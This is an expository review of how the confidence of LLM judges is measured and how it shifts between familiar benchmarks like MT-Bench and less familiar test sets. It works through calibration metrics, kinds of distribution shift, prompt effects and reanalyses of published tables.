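# How the Confidence of LLM Judges Changes Between Common Benchmarks and Unfamiliar Test Sets

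## What is an LLM judge's confidence, and what counts as a shift in test data?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the answers of other language models, called candidate models. Researchers turned to LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers have since put judges to more uses. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe judges that score finished models, supply feedback for training, or label data.

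Evaluation confidence is a number for how sure an LLM judge is of its verdict. One can usually obtain it along with the verdict, and people act on it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, proposes accepting a verdict when the judge is confident and escalating it when the judge is unsure. Such a rule assumes that a given confidence means the same thing on new data as on the data used to choose the cut-off. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* that judges' confidence changes from one test set to another, which puts that assumption in doubt.

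### Single-answer grading and pairwise comparison

In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question q and one answer r and assigns a score, s = f(q, r), where f is the judge model and its written criteria. Xie and colleagues used whole-number scores from 0 to 9. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the question and two answers and states a preference, p = f(q, r₁, r₂), which can be 1, 2 or a tie.

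One of their examples uses both single-answer grading and pairwise comparison. The instruction asks for a unique trait of the raccoon. Answer 1 describes the animal's black facial mask. Answer 2 says raccoons can open and close their eyes while their eyes are closed, which is nonsense. When the judge grades the answers singly, it gives them 7 and 6. When it compares them directly, it picks Answer 1 on the grounds that the trait in Answer 2 is incorrect. The one-point gap barely reflects the difference between a true answer and a false one, and Zheng and colleagues had warned that single-answer grading may miss subtle differences. They also expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than comparisons if the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison scales less well, however, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

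An LLM judge also has position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or, less often, second). When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. Studies score contradictory verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues counted them as ties, whereas Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, counted them as errors. Accuracy figures computed under different rules are not directly comparable.

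Single-answer grading and pairwise comparison also have different confidence scales. A judge can pick one of ten scores with a probability just above 0.1, but it needs a probability of at least a third to pick one of three preferences. On MT-Bench, a common set of chat questions, the six general-purpose judges in Xie and colleagues' study averaged a confidence of 0.654 in single-answer grading and 0.797 in pairwise comparison. Xie and colleagues suggest that having a second answer to compare makes the judgment more decisive. That may well be true, but having fewer options also tends to raise confidence.

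### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The most direct measure of evaluation confidence is the probability of the token that states the verdict:

c = P(v | x)

Here v is the verdict token and x is all the text before it. If the judge's probabilities are 0.70 for "1", 0.20 for "2" and 0.10 for "Tie", its verdict is 1 and its confidence is 0.70. Xie and colleagues used this measure and distinguished it from response confidence, which is the average probability of all the tokens in the candidate model's answer.

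The judge's confidence depends heavily on what x contains. Under a chain-of-thought prompt, the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and that reasoning becomes part of x. The verdict token then mostly follows from what the judge has already written, so its probability can be high even when the reasoning is bad. Output format also matters. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini return its verdicts in JSON, a structured data format. They found probabilities above 0.999 for at least 99.4% of verdicts, which leaves too little variation to detect any shift in the test data.

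A simpler approach is to ask. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) contains a typical prompt, which requests a number n from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). The confidence is then

c = n / 100

Asking a judge for a number works with any model that returns text, but the replies are sometimes unreadable. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for a single number between 0 and 1 and entered 0.5 when they couldn't read the reply. One judge's replies were unreadable 21% of the time, and the failure rate varied between 2% and 11% across harmless rewordings of the prompt.

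Another measure combines the stated number with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over all ten digits d that the model could have written, not just the one it wrote, and weights them by their probabilities: c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05). A model with probability 0.6 on "8" and 0.4 on "9" has a confidence of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

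The remaining measure is agreement among repeated samples. One runs the judge N times with some randomness switched on, takes the most frequent verdict v, and computes

c = (number of samples with verdict v) / N

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried between 5 and 30 samples and got their best results with 10. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute per judgment as one, and the confidence can move only in steps of 0.1. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether a measurement repeats, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. Agreement measures only reliability, so a judge that makes the same mistake in all ten samples still has an agreement of 1.0.

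Only the verdict-token probability and the hybrid need access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but commercial providers often withhold them. According to Qi and colleagues, no version of Anthropic's Claude exposed them as of March 2026, nor did OpenAI's reasoning models when reasoning was on. Those OpenAI models also didn't expose the temperature setting, which controls how much repeated samples vary, and this somewhat weakens the agreement measure.

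### Calibration and ranking

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of its verdicts with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A judge ranks verdicts well if the right ones tend to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. Ten invented verdicts show how a judge can have one property without the other.

| Verdict | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
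|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

Mean confidence is 7.6 / 10 = 0.76. Six of the ten verdicts are right, so accuracy is 0.60 and the judge is overconfident by 0.16. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that LLM judges commonly err in this direction.

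Expected calibration error (ECE) looks inside that average. One sorts the n verdicts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and weights each gap by the group's size nₘ:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

The four verdicts at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The four at 0.7 also have an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.05 in the other direction. The two at 0.6 are both wrong, a gap of 0.60. So ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. This is larger than the overall gap of 0.16 because gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. ECE depends on how the verdicts are grouped, and putting all ten into one group would lower it to 0.16.

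The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier = (1 / n) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The last column of the table adds up to 2.32, so the Brier score is 0.232. Lower is better.

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong verdicts make 24 pairs. Each of the three right verdicts at 0.9 ranks above three wrong verdicts and ties with one, for 3.5 points. Each of the three right verdicts at 0.7 ranks above two, ties with one and ranks below one, for 2.5 points. The total is 3 × 3.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 18, so AUROC is 18 / 24 = 0.75. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

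Subtracting 0.16 from every confidence lowers the mean to 0.60, which equals accuracy, so the judge is no longer overconfident on average. AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the verdicts has not changed. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing adjustment of confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. Yet ECE falls only to 0.176, since the verdicts now at 0.54 are right 75% of the time and those now at 0.44 are never right. Agreement between mean confidence and accuracy is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Conversely, a judge that reports 0.60 for all ten verdicts has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and its confidence is of no use for deciding which verdicts to check.

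Qi and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49 from the verdict-token probabilities of three open-weight Qwen3.5 models. These are below the chance level of 0.5, so the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

The choice of confidence measure can also change the results, so a finding about a judge's confidence strictly applies only to the measure used. Xie and colleagues compared the three measures in pairwise comparison on MT-Bench and saw the same broad patterns, such as higher confidence when judge and candidate come from one model family. But calibration can differ between measures. When Radharapu and colleagues ran a Qwen 32B judge on the test set JudgeBench, its ECE was 0.107 with stated numbers and 0.276 with a version of the agreement measure.

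### What can change between two test sets

The source set is the test set used to check or calibrate a judge, and the target set is the new one on which the judge is used. The confidence shift is the mean evaluation confidence on the target set minus the mean on the source set. For example, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 is a shift of −0.06. The sign matters because a rise and a fall call for different responses.

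A distribution shift is a difference between the data in the two sets. A judge's input consists of questions and answers, and either can change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, therefore draw the questions from one distribution and the answers from another. They trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to olympiad-style maths problems and then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. Accuracy dropped for every judge. The judges also lost some accuracy on questions absent from their training, even when the same models wrote the answers. A familiar benchmark can thus become a new test set for a judge when the models answering its questions improve.

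Shifts also differ in how they affect the link between confidence and correctness. In Afrin and Shihab's set-up, the judge states the probability that an answer is correct.

Under a covariate shift, the mix of questions and answers changes, but the chance that any particular answer to a question is correct stays the same. Such a shift can still make a calibrated judge miscalibrated. Suppose the judge assigns a confidence of 0.8 to both general-knowledge answers, of which 90% are correct, and maths answers, of which 70% are correct. On a source set with equal numbers of each, 80% of answers are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. On a target set of only maths answers, its confidence is still 0.8, but 70% are correct.

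*The share of correct answers changes.* This is a label shift if correct answers and wrong answers each look the same as before. It might happen because the candidate model is weaker. Say the judge gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 70% of all answers are correct, then 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 90%, of the high-scoring answers are correct. If only 45% of all answers are correct, the figure is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.11), or 77%. The high score has become less trustworthy even though the judge has not changed. In pairwise comparison, a change in the share of true ties can have a similar effect.

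A conditional shift directly changes reliability at a given confidence, because the same input has a different chance of being correct. This can happen when two test sets define a good answer differently, such as one by factual correctness and the other by human taste. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a judge reports a confidence of 1/4 for half the answers and 3/4 for the other half. On the source set, these confidences exactly match the share of answers that are correct. On the target set, the shares are reversed, so answers scored 1/4 are correct three times in four. Calibration error rises from 0 to 1/2, even though half of all answers are correct on each set. The spread of confidences is also identical on both sets, so nobody could detect the shift from the confidences alone, however many they collected.

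Real test sets seldom isolate one kind of shift. Afrin and Shihab took eight ordinary tasks, from school maths to summarisation, and trained a simple classifier to tell one task's questions from another's by their wording. Its median AUROC was 1.0. The questions overlap so little between tasks that there are hardly any comparable inputs for checking whether reliability has stayed the same.

### Familiarity, difficulty and four common test sets

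People often describe a new test set as "harder" or "less familiar" as though these were one thing. Familiarity is a matter of how much the judge's training text resembled the questions. Difficulty is a matter of how often the judge gets them wrong. All four combinations occur:

- **Familiar and easy:** choosing between "Madrid" and "Barcelona" as the capital of Spain.
- **Familiar and hard:** checking a long proof with one false step, for an old olympiad problem whose solution is all over the internet.
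- **Unfamiliar and easy:** working out how many more kilograms a Chinese weightlifter lifted than a Korean one at the 2024 Paris Olympics, with every lift listed in the question. The event was new to judges trained before it, but the sums are schoolwork (309 − 299 = 10).
- **Unfamiliar and hard:** choosing the better of two news reports on a rugby match at the same Games, where one report has the date wrong by a day. GPT-4o preferred the report with the wrong date.

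Both Olympic examples come from a test set that Xie and colleagues wrote. GPT-4o's F1 score (a measure of agreement with the human labels, at most 1) was 0.857 on the maths items and 0.391 on the writing items. The material was equally recent in both categories, so newness alone does not explain the difference.

The same distinction helps classify the four test sets that recur in this literature. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and role-play. The PandaLM test set, from *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), has 170 instructions and about 1,000 pairs of answers, with preference labels from three human annotators. Xie and colleagues treat MT-Bench as common and difficult and PandaLM as unfamiliar, so moving from one to the other changes both familiarity and difficulty.

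The label "unfamiliar" is questionable. PandaLM's instructions come from a set of 252 that *Self-Instruct* (2022) presented as a test of unfamiliar instructions for the models of that time. They were published about half a year before MT-Bench, the supposedly common benchmark, and both were public by the time GPT-4o came out in 2024. The human labels published with the two sets also can't be used to measure these judges' accuracy, because Xie and colleagues took only the questions and had Llama 2 models write new answers, which the labels don't cover.

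Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* for reward models, which score answers during training, but researchers now use it for LLM judges too. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. MT-Bench supplied 105 of these items, so the two benchmarks are not independent. RewardBench has also become fairly easy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier judges averaged 89% accuracy on it and 68% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of preference pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that scores are about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2*, which uses new human-written prompts.

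JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. To make the pairs difficult, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair therefore has a correct answer and a subtly incorrect one in the same style. In 2024, GPT-4o judged these pairs only slightly better than chance. Judges still differ in accuracy on JudgeBench after two years of public exposure, with the 14 fast decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) spanning 18 points.

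## How far does confidence move between MT-Bench and less familiar instructions?

Xie and colleagues ran the same judges on MT-Bench and the PandaLM test set and compared their mean confidence. With the standard prompt, most shifts were a few hundredths. In pairwise comparison, all six general-purpose judges were more confident on the supposedly unfamiliar PandaLM instructions, by 0.053 on average. In single-answer grading, four were more confident and two were less confident, and average confidence hardly changed.

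The general-purpose judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3-70B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen2-72B. Three other judges, two sizes of Prometheus 2 and PandaLM-7B, were trained specifically for evaluation. PandaLM-7B comes from the same project as the PandaLM test set. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results come from judges several generations behind those of late 2026.

Each judge evaluated answers to the 80 first-turn questions of MT-Bench and the 170 PandaLM instructions. In single-answer grading, it scored answers by Llama-2-7B. In pairwise comparison, it compared answers by Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, once in each order. The commercial models ran at temperature 0, and the open-weight models always chose the most probable token, so sampling noise should have little effect on the results. Under the default prompt, the judge gives its verdict before explaining it,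 so no written reasoning can influence the probability of the verdict token.

In Xie and colleagues' raccoon example, the judge scored the true answer 7 with a confidence of 0.70 and the nonsensical answer 6 with a confidence of 0.66. Its confidence in preferring the true answer was 0.89. The candidate models' confidence in their own responses was 0.88 for the true answer and 0.69 for the nonsensical one.

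### Shifts with the default prompt

| Judge | Pairwise: MT-Bench | Pairwise: PandaLM | Shift | Single: MT-Bench | Single: PandaLM | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.809 | +0.110 | 0.417 | 0.473 | +0.056 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | +0.044 | 0.605 | 0.645 | +0.040 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.848 | 0.884 | +0.036 | 0.629 | 0.594 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.791 | 0.849 | +0.058 | 0.644 | 0.548 | −0.096 |
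| Llama-2-70B | 0.908 | 0.931 | +0.023 | 0.953 | 0.960 | +0.007 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.762 | 0.806 | +0.044 | 0.675 | 0.692 | +0.017 |
| Mean | 0.797 | 0.850 | +0.053 | 0.654 | 0.652 | −0.002 |

Xie and colleagues list the differences without their signs, and the average shifts are similar: 0.042 in single-answer grading and 0.053 in pairwise comparison. The two settings differ much more once the signs are restored. The single-answer shifts nearly cancel, so their average is close to zero even though the individual shifts are not. In pairwise comparison every shift has the same sign, so the average represents the direction fairly, though not the size of the shift for GPT-4o.

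Their explanation is that a language model learns from its training data which tokens are likely in each context, and its confidence varies because some contexts leave several tokens plausible. This may well be true, but they didn't test it, and they had no measure of how closely either test set resembled any judge's training data. The simplest version of the idea, that unfamiliar material makes a judge less confident, also predicts the wrong sign for 10 of the 12 shifts in the table.

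Difficulty is at least as good an explanation. All six judges gave Llama-2-7B higher scores on PandaLM than on MT-Bench, averaging 7.06 against 6.46, which suggests that the PandaLM instructions were easier to answer. They might also have been easier to judge, but this too is untested, and it fits some judges badly. The average score that Llama-3-70B gave rose slightly, from 7.25 to 7.42, while its confidence in those scores fell by 0.096.

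In single-answer grading, a judge can have low confidence in its score without doubting the answer's quality. If it gives a score of 7 a probability of 0.55 and a score of 8 a probability of 0.40, its confidence is only 0.55, but it is nearly certain that the answer is good. In pairwise comparison, the same split between "answer 1" and "answer 2" means the judge is unsure which answer is better. Mean confidence doesn't separate hesitation between neighbouring scores from real doubt about quality, so the single-answer column is harder to interpret than the pairwise one.

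The pairwise column is harder to interpret because the mix of verdicts changed. GPT-4o-mini called a tie in 12% of its comparisons on MT-Bench and 33% on PandaLM, so its shift of +0.044 was measured across different mixes of ties and preferences. Across all six judges, the share of ties was 24% on both sets, so ties are unlikely to explain the general rise.

Response confidence moved much less than evaluation confidence. Xie and colleagues measured it for six candidate models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and found an average absolute difference of 0.014 between the two test sets. It fell for five of the six and rose for InternLM2.5-7B, from 0.782 to 0.810. They conclude that evaluation confidence is more sensitive to the data than response confidence. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because many of the tokens that go into response confidence are almost determined by grammar or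 the preceding words, whereas evaluation confidence depends on the one token that decides the verdict. The candidates were also much smaller than most of the judges. A fairer test would have used the same models as both candidates and judges and compared similar tokens.

It is also unclear whether other measures of confidence would shift in the same way, because Xie and colleagues tried stated confidence and agreement among repeated samples only on MT-Bench. On that benchmark, changing the measure could affect confidence more than changing the test set did in the table above. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 0.848 by token probability and 0.755 by its own stated confidence, a difference of 0.093. For Qwen2-72B, the agreement measure fell from 0.765 with 5 samples to 0.657 with 20. Using 5 samples on one test set and 20 on another could therefore produce a sizeable apparent shift that comes only from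 the number of samples.

### Shifts when the judge writes something first

Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a chain-of-thought prompt and with a reference prompt, in which the judge first writes its own short answer and then uses it as a guide. The table shows the confidence shift from MT-Bench to PandaLM under each prompt. Its means are calculated from the individual rows in the paper's appendix because several of the averages printed there don't match those rows. For chain-of-thought grading on MT-Bench, for example, the printed average is 0.886, but the six general judges average 0.796.

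| Judge | Single: chain-of-thought | Single: reference | Pairwise: chain-of-thought | Pairwise: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.072 | 0.000 | +0.026 | −0.025 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.028 | −0.008 | +0.006 | +0.007 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +0.060 | −0.005 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| Llama-3-70B | +0.146 | +0.023 | 0.000 | +0.006 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.013 | −0.001 | −0.005 | +0.008 |
| Qwen2-72B | +0.089 | +0.084 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
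| Mean, signed | +0.064 | +0.016 | +0.012 | +0.001 |
| Mean, absolute | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Chain-of-thought prompting reduces the mean absolute shift from 0.053 to 0.013 in pairwise comparison but increases it from 0.042 to 0.068 in single-answer grading. Llama-3-70B changes most. Its single-answer shift goes from −0.096 with the default prompt to +0.146 with chain-of-thought, because reasoning first raised its confidence more on PandaLM (from 0.548 to 0.975) than on MT-Bench (from 0.644 to 0.829). GPT-4o's large pairwise shift of +0.110 becomes slightly negative with the reference prompt. The sign of a confidence shift can therefore depend on the prompt, even for the same judge and pair of test sets.

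Changing the prompt also shifted confidence more than changing the test set did. Chain-of-thought prompting raised confidence in all 24 combinations of judge, setting and test set. In single-answer grading, the average rise was 0.14 on MT-Bench and 0.21 on PandaLM, several times the typical difference between the two sets. The reference prompt lowered confidence in 6 of the 24 combinations. For example, when GPT-3.5-Turbo compared answers on PandaLM, its confidence fell from 0.884 to 0.809.

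The pairwise shifts under chain-of-thought are small partly because average confidence on MT-Bench is already 0.972, so it can rise by at most 0.028. GPT-4o's remaining doubt, 1 − c, falls by 37% with the default prompt (from 0.301 to 0.191) and by 43% with chain-of-thought (from 0.060 to 0.034). By this measure, GPT-4o is about as sensitive to the test set with chain-of-thought as with the default prompt.

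Xie and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes judges more confident because it reduces ambiguity. They did test the effect of the prompt, since they held the judges and questions fixed and changed only the instructions. They didn't test why it happens, and there is a less flattering possibility. Let x be the question and answers, e an explanation the judge might write, and v the verdict. Over everything the judge might write, the probability of the verdict is

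P(v | x) = Σ P(e | x) · P(v | x, e)

Suppose 60% of the explanations a judge might write favour answer 1 and 40% favour answer 2, and the verdict follows the explanation 99% of the time. The overall probability of answer 1 is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. But a chain-of-thought judge writes only one explanation, and the confidence reading taken after it is P(v | x, e) = 0.99. That reading leaves out the uncertainty about which explanation the judge would write. Repeating the run at temperature 0 wouldn't reveal this uncertainty either, because the judge always writes its most likely explanation.

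Later work supports this reading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that could return a "conflicting" verdict and looked for signs of that option in the token probabilities. The judges had to write their reasoning before the verdict, and the paper concludes that the verdict token only restates a decision already made in that reasoning. An earlier attempt, in which the judge had to answer with a single letter, was no more informative. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, while each of the other verdict letters had a probability below one in ten billion. A probability near 1 in such a case mostly reflects how the answer is written.

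Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the same narrowing directly. They took the whole probability distribution over possible verdicts, rescaled the verdicts to run from 0 to 1, and computed the standard deviation. For GPT-4o scoring single answers on MT-Bench, the average standard deviation was 0.116 without reasoning and 0.041 with it. The spread was smaller with reasoning in all 12 cases they list. But when they used the mean of the distribution as the score, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. The main exception was small models choosing directly between two answers, which were often more accurate with reasoning.

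Xie and colleagues also take a drop in ties as evidence that reasoning lets judges make finer distinctions. GPT-4o's share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 67% to 16%. They report a drop in every experiment, but their results include one exception, Llama-3-70B on MT-Bench, where ties rose from 3 to 4.5 out of 80. Fewer ties show that a judge has become more decisive, but reference labels are needed to check whether it has become better at telling answers apart.

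Token confidence also depends on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) kept a model's answer to a question fixed and computed its token probability after three different preceding texts. The choice of text shifted the comparison between token confidence and stated confidence by about as much as the whole gap between the two. The study covered question answering, but the probability of a judge's verdict is calculated the same way.

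A related problem affects verdict-first prompts. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On those pairs, the probabilities of the verdict letters at the first position mostly favor whichever answer came first. The verdict read from these probabilities flipped on 89.7% of the pairs when the answers changed places, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. A judge's measured confidence could therefore shift between test sets just because it followed the format less often on one of them. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge leads with its verdict, which can be measured with a single pass through the model and no labels.

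### Judging one's own family

In the default results, Llama-2-70B had a confidence of 0.953 when it scored Llama-2-7B's answers on MT-Bench, while the other five judges averaged 0.594. It also gave the highest scores, with a mean of 7.88 against 6.17 for the others. Its confidence on PandaLM was 0.960, and it had the highest confidence in pairwise comparison too. Xie and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, in which the answers are familiar to the judge because models from one family share training text and stylistic habits.

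Every answer in this experiment came from a Llama 2 model, so the results can't show whether Llama-2-70B is confident only when judging its own family or when judging any model. To test this, it would have to grade other families' answers under the same prompt. The closest comparison in the study is the Olympic test set, where none of the candidates was a Llama model. Llama-2-70B's confidence there was 0.973, the second lowest of the six general judges, but this was with a chain-of-thought prompt, and all six were between 0.968 and 0.986.

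There is slightly better evidence that reasoning makes this judge less generous. With chain-of-thought, the mean score it gave on PandaLM fell from 7.92 to 6.97, while the other judges' scores fell by only 0.09 on average. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in self-preference, but it could also be a correction of general leniency. Ruling that out would require the same missing comparison. The judge's confidence rose slightly, from 0.960 to 0.966, even though its scores fell.

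Family resemblance between judges and candidates doesn't explain the shift in confidence between test sets, because the candidates were the same on both. Llama-2-70B's confidence also moved by only 0.007 in single-answer grading, the least of the six judges.

### Specially trained judges

The Prometheus 2 models learned from examples that give a short rationale before the verdict, so they always use a chain-of-thought format. Their scores changed between the test sets, but their confidence barely did.

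| Judge and setting | MT-Bench | PandaLM | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B, single | 0.993 | 0.991 | −0.002 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, single | 0.870 | 0.887 | +0.017 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, pairwise | 0.990 | 0.993 | +0.003 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, pairwise | 0.967 | 0.974 | +0.007 |
| PandaLM-7B, pairwise | 0.596 | 0.704 | +0.108 |

The larger Prometheus model's mean score rose from 4.73 on MT-Bench to 6.10 on PandaLM, and the smaller one's rose from 5.96 to 7.19, but their confidence barely changed. The general judges' scores rose by only 0.60 on average, and Xie and colleagues conclude that specially trained judges seem more sensitive to a change in data. They suggest that teacher forcing may be the cause. In teacher forcing, the usual way of training on worked examples, the model always continues from the correct preceding text and never from its own output, so it may perform poorly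 when its own writing differs from what it learned.

That explanation is speculative, and the pattern it is meant to explain is weak. The figure of 0.60 comes from the default prompt, whereas Prometheus 2 reasons before judging. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the general judges' mean score rises by 1.05, from 5.77 to 6.82. The two Prometheus models rise only slightly more, by 1.22 and 1.38, and GPT-4o (1.41) and Qwen2-72B (1.76) rise more than either. Most of the apparent difference between specialised and general judges therefore comes from the prompts.

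The same correction applies to the level of confidence. In pairwise comparison on MT-Bench, the general judges' confidence is 0.797, far below that of Prometheus 2, but with chain-of-thought it reaches 0.972, between the two Prometheus models. In single-answer grading, the general judges average only 0.796 even with chain-of-thought, well below the smaller Prometheus model's 0.993, so Prometheus 2's training may add some confidence beyond the effect of chain-of-thought.

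PandaLM-7B, which gives its verdict first, has the lowest confidence of any judge in pairwise comparison and one of the largest shifts. Its MT-Bench confidence is 0.617 in the appendix, which would make the shift +0.087. The PandaLM test set is unfamiliar to the other judges, but it comes from the same project as PandaLM-7B and is arguably more familiar to that judge than MT-Bench. This familiarity might explain the rise in its confidence, but GPT-4o's confidence rose by just as much without any such connection.

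### Other judges and test sets

Few later studies report a judge's mean confidence on several test sets, though some publish enough data to work it out. Wang and colleagues measured spreads on both RewardBench and MT-Bench. When GPT-4o chose between two answers without reasoning, its average spread was 0.065 on RewardBench and 0.114 on MT-Bench, so it was less decisive on MT-Bench. In the same task, Llama-3.1-8B's spread was slightly larger on MT-Bench with the no-reasoning prompt (0.331 against 0.318) but smaller with the reasoning prompt (0.186 against 0.215). Llama-3-70B showed the same kind of reversal, on a different pair of test sets and with a different measure.

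Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested open-weight judges from 2024 on up to five sets of preference pairs, with no ties allowed and no reasoning. They report accuracy and ECE. Because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel in ECE,

mean confidence ≤ accuracy + ECE

and the two sides are equal if the judge is overconfident in every group of verdicts. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, this gives 0.731 + 0.239 = 0.970. The table shows the same sum for the other judges and sets. Chatbot Arena is a collection of votes by users on pairs of chatbot answers, and Skywork-Critic is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained specially for pairwise comparison.

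| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.935 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.982 | n/a | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.940 | 0.958 | 0.940 | n/a | n/a |
| Skywork-Critic | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.934 | n/a | n/a |

These figures are upper limits, so the true means could be somewhat lower. If the limits are close to the true means, confidence moved by less than 0.02 among the three common benchmarks and fell by 0.02 to 0.05 from MT-Bench to JudgeBench or PKU-SafeRLHF. The shifts are about as large as those between MT-Bench and PandaLM but in the opposite direction, since here confidence drops on the less common sets. Across the three common benchmarks, Skywork-Critic's confidence varied by 0.012, more than the Qwen judges' (0.003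 to 0.007) but less than Llama-3.1-70B's (0.018). Special training thus made no clear difference to how far confidence moved.

The confidence levels that Badshah and colleagues found are much higher than the 0.70 to 0.91 that Xie and colleagues found for pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench, even though both studies used prompts without prior reasoning. One likely reason is that Badshah and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.62, answer 2 a probability of 0.08 and a tie 0.30. Its confidence is 0.62 with three options, but rises to 0.62 / 0.70 = 0.89 when the tie is excluded and the other two probabilities are rescaled.

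Skywork-Critic is also an example of how confidence can be perfectly stable but worthless. When Badshah and colleagues asked it to state its confidence, the AUROC was exactly 0.500 on all three benchmarks. Its accuracy was 0.771, 0.885 and 0.759, and its calibration errors were 0.271, 0.384 and 0.259, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.5 would produce. Its confidence would then not shift between test sets, because it contains no information about any of them.

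Researchers have mostly used newer judges to study a different question, which is whether confidence remains useful after the data change. Afrin and Shihab did this with 13 judges and eight kinds of task. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b judge their own programs with a single "Yes" or "No". They tried several signals for spotting wrong verdicts, including the verdict token's probability, on LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that call software libraries). None of the signals carried over reliably between the two benchmarks.

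How one combines the two answer orders turns out to matter a good deal for the size of a shift. Suppose a judge always gives the first answer a probability of 0.95. Each verdict looks very confident, although the judge contradicts itself when the answers trade places. Badshah and colleagues therefore also average the probabilities for the same answer over both orders before taking the larger one:

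c = max(p̄, 1 − p̄), with p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

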